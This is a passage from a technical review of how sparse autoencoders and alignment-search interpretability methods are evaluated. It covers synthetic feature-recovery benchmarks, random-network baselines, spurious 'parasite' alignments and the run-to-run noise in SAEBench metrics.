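A feature counted as recovered if this was above 0.8. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that trains nested parts of the dictionary) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

In a second data set, a few features were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in language models. The most common appeared on about one input in 16, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones. A feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it.

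In this second test, L0 and explained variance, the two numbers on the usual plot, could not distinguish TopK from the other three designs. Korznikov and colleagues set the target L0 to 20 for all four designs, and explained variance was 0.71 for all four without being fixed. Only recovery differed, and researchers can measure it only when they know the features.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because of its hard constraint on the number of active latents per input. BatchTopK can use more latents on some inputs and fewer on others, and JumpReLU can adjust its thresholds, which gives training more ways to reduce error without finding the features. If they are right, the constraint that makes L0 useless for comparing SAEs also makes TopK a good method. When a method fixes a metric, researchers therefore have reason to look for other evidence about the method, but not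 to reject it.

Their explanation is still a conjecture, because they did not vary the strictness of the constraint while holding everything else equal. The advantage cannot come from giving each input the right number of latents. With 3,200 independent features, the number active on an input has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so TopK, which always uses 20 latents, used the wrong number for roughly nine inputs in ten.

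### A larger benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built *SynthSAEBench*, whose data are meant to look more like a language model's. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are active on each input. Some features are much more common than others, and many form hierarchies. For example, a feature for a dog breed can be active only when the feature for dogs is, and the features for two breeds cannot be active together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

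They measure recovery in several ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then takes the average over the $L$ pairs:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\cos(f_i,d_j)\right|$$

A separate uniqueness score is the number of different features that are the closest match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. It falls when many latents represent the same feature.

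These scores measure the directions of latents but not when they fire, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and F1 combines the two.

A latent can match a feature's direction yet never fire when the feature is present, so the two kinds of score can give opposite results. In the toy network of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, this happened for two of the 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of the 22 in a badly trained one. One cause is that the network sometimes stores two features in exactly opposite directions. A similarity measure that ignores the sign matches one latent to both features, but the latent fires only for one.

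Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each value. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. It trains the first 128, first 512 and first 2,048 latents each to reconstruct the input alone, as well as the full set, which pushes general features into the early latents. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. It chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. On the usual plot, Matching Pursuit would rank first and Matryoshka would rank low.

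To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit's more flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps between features to fit the input.

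The best SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88, whereas classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs did not fully separate it. However, the SAEs had no labels, and an SAE with a quarter as many latents as features is likely to mix some features together.

Results on the benchmark also suggest that the best L0 depends on the researcher's purpose. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a further finding by Chanin that the L0 at which latents point in the best directions differs from the L0 at which they fire most accurately. A researcher who wants to steer a model along a direction might therefore prefer a different k from one who wants to detect a concept.

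### When two synthetic tests disagree

The Matryoshka design recovered features best on *SynthSAEBench*, but Shi and colleagues note that it recovered only 0.03% of features in the simpler data of Korznikov and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Korznikov and colleagues count only features that pass a threshold, whereas MCC is an average that includes partial similarity. Shi and colleagues warn against treating such percentages as if they all measured the same recovery rate.

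Scoring can't explain why the ranking changed, however. The data probably matter more, because Matryoshka's nested training suits a hierarchy of general and specific features, which *SynthSAEBench* has and the other data set lacks. Matryoshka stayed ahead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed many properties of their data, but they made the hierarchy deeper rather than removing it.

According to an approximation in *SynthSAEBench*, the features in the 100-dimensional data also overlap more than twice as much as those in the benchmark. The approximation puts the typical overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour at $\sqrt{\ln N/D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions.

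It is also unclear how general TopK's advantage is. *SynthSAEBench* compares L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, but not plain TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left it out of *Sparse but Wrong* as well, because they expected it to behave like BatchTopK, but the two behaved very differently in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

### Letting k vary by input

TopK uses the same number of latents for a photograph of a bird against the sky as for one of a crowded street. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue that this forces an SAE to add noise to simple inputs and leave out concepts from complex ones. BatchTopK already lets the number vary, but they call this variation largely incidental. An input can produce many strong activations because several latents are redundant rather than because it contains many concepts.

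Their SAE has a small extra network that reads each input $x$ and predicts how many latents it needs:

$$\hat{k}(x)=\sigma(\text{MLP}(x))\cdot k_{\max}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the first factor between 0 and 1, so the prediction stays below the maximum $k_{\max}$. A penalty discourages the average prediction from exceeding a budget k. Exact TopK selection would block the training signal to the small network, so for most of training the SAE uses a smooth version that gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1. In the last phase of training and afterwards, it keeps only the predicted number of latents, rounded to a whole number.

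The penalty still largely determines the average L0, but the L0 of each input can vary, so it can serve as a metric. It should be higher for inputs that contain more features. On images, the predictions look sensible, with low values for single objects on plain backgrounds and high values for images with text or several objects. The network can be fooled, though. Covering part of an image with a black rectangle lowered the prediction less than blurring did, apparently because the network treated the sharp edges as information.

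Other results were mixed. With a budget of 100 on the image model CLIP, TopK had an L0 of exactly 100 and explained 90.4% of the variance. The new SAE had an L0 of 104 and explained 90.6%, while BatchTopK had an L0 of 108 and explained 91.2%. BatchTopK's small lead may come from using more latents.

On Gemma-2-2b, Stępień and colleagues measured absorption, which happens when a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. With a budget of 40, the absorption rate was 0.226 for their SAE, 0.275 for TopK and 0.056 for Matryoshka. With a budget of 20, TopK had a lower rate than their SAE (0.255 against 0.299). Training their SAE on Gemma took about six hours, compared with two and a half for the other designs.

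The argument for a variable k is plausible, but these experiments can't settle it, because nobody knows how many features a photograph or a sentence contains. On synthetic data, researchers could compare each prediction with the true number. The closest existing evidence favors a fixed k. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered far more features than BatchTopK, even though the number of active features varied. That result is evidence against the way BatchTopK varies k, but a network that learns how many latents an input needs might do better.

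### What synthetic data cannot show

All these data sets, like SAEs themselves, are built on the assumption that a feature is a direction and an activation is a sum of features. Real models may not satisfy it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that some features in language models have a circular structure, and an SAE that recovers every synthetic feature could still be the wrong tool for such features.

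Researchers also have to choose how many features to create, how common each one is, and how strongly they correlate and overlap. Nobody knows the right values for a language model. To keep overlap realistic in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set it to the level they estimate a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. They acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

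They therefore present the benchmark as a minimum test. An SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model, though passing does not guarantee that it will. Failure supports this conclusion only if the synthetic data are no harder than a real model in other ways. Matryoshka SAEs failed almost completely on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, yet they do well on SAEBench, a set of tests on real language models. The synthetic data may have been unrealistically difficult, or high SAEBench scores may reflect something other than recovering features.

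*SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns from real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs probe well but reconstruct poorly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse. This makes its data more credible, although researchers already knew of these patterns when they built the benchmark. A stronger test would be to predict something new from the synthetic data and then confirm it on a language model. The link between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing comes closest to this, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso developed the measure on synthetic data and then found the expected bend near the best probing scores in two language models.

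The strongest conclusion from synthetic data is that lower error at the same L0 does not always mean better features. This conclusion depends less on realistic data because one counterexample is enough to establish it, and the 50-feature data provide one. They do not show how often such cases occur in language models, which depends on how many inputs contain more active features than k allows.

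## Interpretability scores compared with random baselines

On a real language model, researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the true features. But they can build a null baseline, which is a system that they know lacks what they are looking for. They give it the same constraint as the real system and score it the same way. If it scores as well as the real one, the metric does not measure what the researchers claimed. A similar test for preference benchmarks uses a model that gives every question the same answer.

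Researchers can build a random baseline for an SAE in two ways. They can replace part of the SAE with random numbers and apply it to a normal language model, which tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned. They can also train a normal SAE on a language model with random weights, which tests whether the score depends on what the language model learned. L0 can't distinguish the baseline from the real system in either case, because both have the same L0, but metrics that training leaves free might.

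### Three ways to score latents

Automated interpretation measures how well a short description of a latent predicts when it fires. In the version Korznikov and colleagues use, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a description such as "sentiment terms" based on up to 15 of the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. A second copy of the model is then given the description and 100 texts, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

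Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. Researchers pick the one or five latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a linear classifier on those latents alone. Chanin explains that high accuracy with few latents means concepts correspond to small numbers of latents. Random guessing again gives an accuracy of 0.5.

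Causal editing tests whether researchers can use latents to change one fact in a model without disturbing others. Korznikov and colleagues test this with RAVEL. Given the sentence "Paris is in France", they overwrite some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to select which ones. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect would get about 0 for the first and about 1 for the second, so it would score about 0.5.

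### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE in which one part stayed random or nearly so:

- **Random decoder:** the latents' directions are random vectors that training cannot change.
- **Random encoder:** the encoder weights are random, and training adjusts only the latents' thresholds and decoder directions.
- **Decoder near its random start:** training can move each direction, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

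The third baseline came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 and 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Each figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that metric, and the results for the separate baselines are more mixed:

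| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The random decoder did well on probing, but its editing score was not far above the 0.5 expected from an edit with no effect. Only the decoder kept close to its random initialization matched the trained SAE on editing.

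Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with three seeds for each SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore a little too strong, although the trained SAEs' advantage was often small.

Some of the close editing results are weak evidence about random SAEs, because the trained ones barely worked either. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one JumpReLU baseline failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.500 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE, so the editing test barely distinguished a working SAE from a broken one at these layers.

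Explained variance was significantly higher for the trained SAE in all 30 comparisons, but this was almost guaranteed. A frozen SAE minimises the same error with fewer adjustable weights, so its lowest possible error can't be below the full SAE's. A trained SAE can therefore score higher than a random baseline on a metric simply because it has more weights to optimise for that metric. On synthetic data, SAEs with high explained variance still missed most of the features.

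### How random the baselines are

The decoder held near its random start can still learn a lot. If a direction $d$ has a similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$, then

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a real feature will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to $r$. Training can then point $u$ along the feature, which gives the latent a similarity of about 0.6 to it. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

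Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but not a partial one. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which by the same geometry still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a feature. The probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Most of the performance remained, but even these directions were not purely random.

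A good baseline also has to randomise the part of the system that the metric measures. Automated interpretation and probing depend on when latents fire, and so mainly on the encoder. For these metrics, a random encoder is a better null baseline than a random decoder with a trained encoder. Only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation with a random encoder, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so this metric can distinguish a trained encoder from a random one.

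The probing score fell to 0.638 with a random encoder. This is still well above chance, partly because the dictionary is so large. The largest of 73,728 random draws from a bell curve is typically more than four standard deviations above the mean, so some latent will correlate with almost any concept by luck. Researchers then select that latent for the probe. A larger dictionary can therefore raise the score without containing better features.

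The same baselines also did well against TopK, the design that recovered features best on synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's advantage is therefore an artifact of the synthetic setup, but this doesn't follow from their results. If these metrics can't show whether an SAE has learned real features, a close score doesn't show that TopK has failed to learn them. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK recovered features best when they repeated the comparison on the more structured data of *SynthSAEBench*.

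Using several baselines can reveal problems that a single baseline would miss. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs on the image model CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. The monosemanticity score MS barely distinguished the three. Another metric, CKNNA, was lower for random activations than for the trained SAEs, as it should be, but higher for the untrained SAE. A researcher who tested CKNNA only against random activations would have accepted it. Only three scores passed both tests on both image collections. Two of them match latents to concepts, and the third is TAPAScore.

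### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model;
- the model before any training;
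- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the original embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens);
- a control with trained weights, in which fresh noise replaced the vector of each token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

Each description was scored by highlighting some tokens in each text and asking a language model whether the latent fired on them. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance and other reconstruction metrics were also broadly similar for the two versions.

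The result depends on the model. In the smallest Pythia models, automated interpretation gave random versions lower scores than trained ones. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers and on models of chess games also found a clear difference between trained and random models. They suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are naturally sparse. Most words and topics are absent from most texts, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

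A different measurement did separate the random models from the trained ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest examples, and then the entropy of these shares:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the random models, entropy was usually low, because latents fired on one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

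High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, however, because the noise control had high entropy and poor descriptions. The random models had good descriptions but low entropy. Only the later layers of trained models combined good descriptions with high entropy, so a researcher would need both measurements to tell the three apart.

A random transformer's activations also retain some of the structure of its input, which helps explain its high scores. Suppose the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse features $z$ the same. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser.

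An SAE trained on a random transformer could therefore find a real latent for the word "Paris", and an accurate description of it would deserve a high score. The score would be misleading only as evidence that the transformer had learned something. Heap and colleagues claim that an average interpretation score cannot show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more.

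### A search that maximises its own score

SAE training does not directly optimise interpretation or probing scores. A random baseline is even more important for other interpretability methods where researchers search for the explanation that maximises a score and then report that score.

One example is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm that calculates an intermediate variable. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, the source, and copy part of its internal state into a run on another input, the base. If that part holds the variable, the network's output should change as the algorithm's would if the variable were set to its value from the source. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions in which the two outputs match.

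Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

It outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2>1.8$, which is correct for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then combines them.

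Suppose $h_1$ holds the first variable, the base is (0, 1), and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first variable from the source gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false". This is the only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source for which the network and the algorithm disagree, so the IIA for this variable is 15/16, or 94%.

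The network represents both variables, but each neuron holds a mixture of them because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If the researchers rotate the neurons' values back before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly $x_1$, the second is exactly $x_2$, and the IIA is 100%.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates this step. With the network's weights fixed, it uses gradient descent to find the rotation that makes interventions agree with the algorithm most often. Geiger and colleagues tested it on a network that received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the first pair matched if and only if the second did. For an algorithm that checks each pair separately, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. DAS did not make every algorithm fit, since its IIA stayed near the chance level of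 50% for an algorithm that only stores the first object.

Geiger and colleagues also ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on random networks that could not do the task. With small hidden layers, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed at chance, which they took as evidence that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. But IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. This rise is a reason for caution, because a larger hidden layer gave the search more ways to succeed in a network that had learned nothing.

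### When any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a simple kind of map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any one-to-one function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as text strings can.
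2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that produces it.
4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, each internal state still identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complex map can recover the input and compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. Under the third assumption, the map can also select an internal state after a swap that gives the answer the algorithm requires, so all of the algorithm's computation can take place in the map.

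The theorem covers interventions that use values some input could produce, as in ordinary DAS experiments. When the maps are unrestricted, IIA is a forced metric because every algorithm can reach 100% on every network that meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the right map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this separately.

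Sutter and colleagues' main language task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They tried to align it with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network as the map. IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models cannot do the task and so don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

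The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but a map with eight layers had an IIA near 100% at every step, including before training began. Linear maps approached a perfect score only late in training, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. For this model, IIA measured with a linear map could distinguish a trained network from a random one, but IIA measured with the eight-layer map could not.

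Powerful maps also erased differences in score between a network's layers. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps worked well in early layers but much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the result of each comparison. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. However, IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small to extract the object, although the information seemed to be there. An algorithm can therefore fail to align because the map is too limited.

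### Limiting the search

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts in linear subspaces. It also excludes some suspicious alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with two circuits. The first checks whether its first two inputs match and whether its last two match, then compares the results. The second also checks the first pair, but calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, without storing whether the last pair match. Comparing its result for the first pair with its final answer still gives that information, so a one-to-one but nonlinear relabelling turns the second circuit into the first.

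Networks may store some concepts non-linearly. A linear search would miss these, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the network does not use them. Linear maps can also perform part of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

Another reply is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. There is some evidence that a map's complexity is informative. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, simpler maps became sufficient, until non-linear maps with only one or two layers reached 100% IIA. Researchers could therefore report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA, much as they compare SAEs at the same L0. But no principle determines how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Researchers who trained classifiers on internal activations had the same debate and, according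 to Sutter and colleagues, never resolved it.

The third option is to test the map on interventions that the search did not use. This works only if the new interventions differ enough from the old ones. The 100% result on random models came from held-out sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low. The map apparently encoded facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the model's state.

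Philosophers faced a similar problem long before DAS. An early account held that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped to the steps of that computation. Critics' triviality arguments convinced many that this account needed stricter criteria. David Chalmers proposed requiring the system's parts to have the same causal relationships as the parts of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard build on this causal approach but argue that the choice of permitted maps still matters. They recommend studying it through generalisation and prediction, which supports testing alignments on new cases.

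### Spurious pathways in linear maps

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can produce convincing but false alignments. Their opening example is a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). Nothing else in the model reads this neuron. A direction elsewhere in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

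Now suppose a map uses a direction halfway between the two. Let $g$ be the gender value and $n$ the position along the verb direction. Swapping the combined coordinate from source to base changes $n$ by

$$\frac{(g_{\text{source}}-g_{\text{base}})+(n_{\text{source}}-n_{\text{base}})}{2}$$

If both subjects are singular and have the same $n$, swapping from a feminine source to a masculine base still moves $n$ by 1. If that is enough to make the verb plural, the intervention has created a connection between gender and verb number that can be mistaken for one the model already uses.

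Sutter and colleagues describe a "parasite feature," which requires one direction that separates inputs and a second, causally unrelated direction that steers outputs. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine the two if the first separates the inputs cleanly enough.

Suppose the inputs form two groups at least $2s$ apart along the first direction, and neither group is wider than $w$. Along the second direction, outputs change reliably beyond $\pm t$, no state lies further out than $a$, and none comes closer to these thresholds than $b$. The map multiplies differences along the first direction by some factor $c$ and adds them to the second. A swap between groups must change the output, which it does if $2sc>a+t$. A swap within a group must leave the output alone, which it does if $wc<b$. A suitable $c$ exists whenever

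$$\frac{a+t}{2s}<\frac{b}{w}$$

They also found the effect in real models. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they searched for a variable that makes verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. No competent model of English should have such a variable. Yet interventions using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates strongly affected held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, probably because a rotation can combine two directions but cannot amplify one.

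This experiment is another kind of random baseline. It runs a normal search on a real network, but for an algorithm that the network almost certainly does not implement. The false alignment also worked on new sentences, so an alignment can pass a test on unseen interventions and still be wrong.

A more worrying case involved addition, where the proposed variable was plausible. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of two-digit sums, and researchers had suggested that it stores whether the units digits produce a carry. If the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none, copying the carry variable should change the answer to the base sum from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well.

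Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model barely used the supposed carry variable, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of map could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which would not make sense if it had found the real carry mechanism.

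Another check is to compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that steers the verb. When Sutter and colleagues aligned the subject's grammatical number, which the model should use, the separating direction could also steer the verb. In the two parasitic cases, the two directions were at right angles. Sutter and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, although their definition does not require it.

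Researchers disagree about what makes an alignment false. Earlier work described similar illusions in which one direction had no effect on the model's output, and critics replied that a real representation can lie partly along such directions. Sutter and colleagues instead object to connecting two causally unrelated directions, even if the model uses both. They admit that causal independence is hard to define in a neural network. The gender example is therefore clearer than the carry example, where the two directions concern related parts of the same calculation.

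### Whether the metric or the method is at fault

For SAEs, a random baseline that scores well is mainly evidence against the metric. Reconstruction training produces the latents, and researchers apply the interpretation, probing and editing scores afterwards. If one score fails, another may still show that the latents are useful. For example, token entropy showed a difference that did not appear in average interpretation scores. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

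Whether a random baseline is relevant also depends on what the SAE is used for or claimed to show. Someone who only wants to edit facts can use an SAE that edits well, even if its directions are close to random. But the baseline undermines the claim that the SAE edits well because it found the model's real features. Similarly, a random transformer is a fair baseline for claims about learned computation, but not for the claim that a latent detects a particular word.

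The method and the metric are harder to separate in DAS. The search selects a map for its high IIA, and researchers often cite the same IIA as evidence that the map is right. If unrestricted maps can reach 100% on a random network, this evidence is worthless, and so is the unrestricted method. A restricted search can still be informative if random networks and implausible algorithms score much lower under the same restriction. Removing the supposed variable provides separate evidence, because the search does not optimise the result of that test.

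Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between the trained system and each baseline over several seeds, instead of a single pass or fail. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE's probing accuracy was 0.721, or 0.221 above chance. The random decoder's accuracy was 0.192 above chance, 87% of the trained SAE's margin. The gap of 0.029 between them was close to the trained SAE's standard deviation across seeds, 0.026.

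## Audits of how well benchmarks separate methods

A gap of 0.029 between a trained SAE and a partly random one is hard to interpret without knowing how much probing scores vary by chance. Chanin measured this variation on an SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that two single runs of the probing test must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. A metric that training doesn't fix can still be too noisy to separate methods, so anyone who replaces a fixed metric has to audit the replacement too.

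### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) considered the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0 necessary but not sufficient, and assembled eight metrics in *SAEBench*. One is a reconstruction score based on the comparison with zeroed activations that Gao and colleagues criticised. Others are automated interpretation, sparse probing, the RAVEL editing test, the absorption rate, and an unlearning test, which checks whether suppressing certain latents removes a model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

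The other two metrics were new. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on a biased sample, for example one in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier can then use gender as a shortcut to profession. Researchers zero the N latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on a balanced sample:

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

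Here $A$ is accuracy, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession without the bias. If zeroing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is 90%, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as dentists and attorneys. Researchers zero the N latents that matter most for one class. The score is the damage to that class's classifier minus the average damage to the others. SCR and TPP should both be high if the SAE keeps each concept in its own small group of latents.

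Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), mainly at L0 values between 40 and 200. But judged only on how well it reconstructed the activations, it ranked fifth of the seven at L0 values below 100.

Dictionary size may help explain this. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, SCR got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka. They suggest that larger dictionaries split a general concept into many narrow latents, and that Matryoshka's nested training prevents this. But the advantage often disappeared at L0 values above 200, and Matryoshka had no lead on SCR in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

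### Repeating a test on the same autoencoder

Chanin's audit covers five of these evaluations and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to the suite later that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on one published SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the score was noise.

If the scores from single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt2$. Chanin had only five runs from which to estimate $\sigma$, so the 95% cut-off comes from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. With $s$ as the estimate of $\sigma$, the smallest reliable difference is

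$$|\Delta|^*=2.78\times\sqrt2\times s\approx3.93\,s$$

For sae-probes with five latents, $s$ was 0.002, which gives a threshold of 0.008, so a researcher can't tell whether an SAE that scores 0.805 is better than one that scores 0.800. For SCR with 500 latents zeroed, $s$ was 0.022 and the threshold was 0.086. TPP with 10 latents had an average score of 0.025 and a threshold of about 0.039, so even an SAE that scored zero would not be reliably worse than the one Chanin tested.

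Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives about $2.3s$. (The audit states $1.6s$, which would be right if $\sigma$ were known exactly.)

These thresholds cover only the noise of the test itself, so a comparison of methods also needs several training runs.

### Following the scores through training

Chanin next trained four deliberately different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them repeatedly during training. A measure of quality should normally rise as training proceeds. With 500 latents zeroed, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, but TPP rose.

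A falling score does not prove that a metric is bad, because concepts may really split into narrower latents as training goes on. But splitting should lower TPP most when researchers zero only a few latents, since they would then miss part of the concept. Instead, TPP rose when Chanin zeroed 10 latents or fewer and fell when Chanin zeroed 50 or more.

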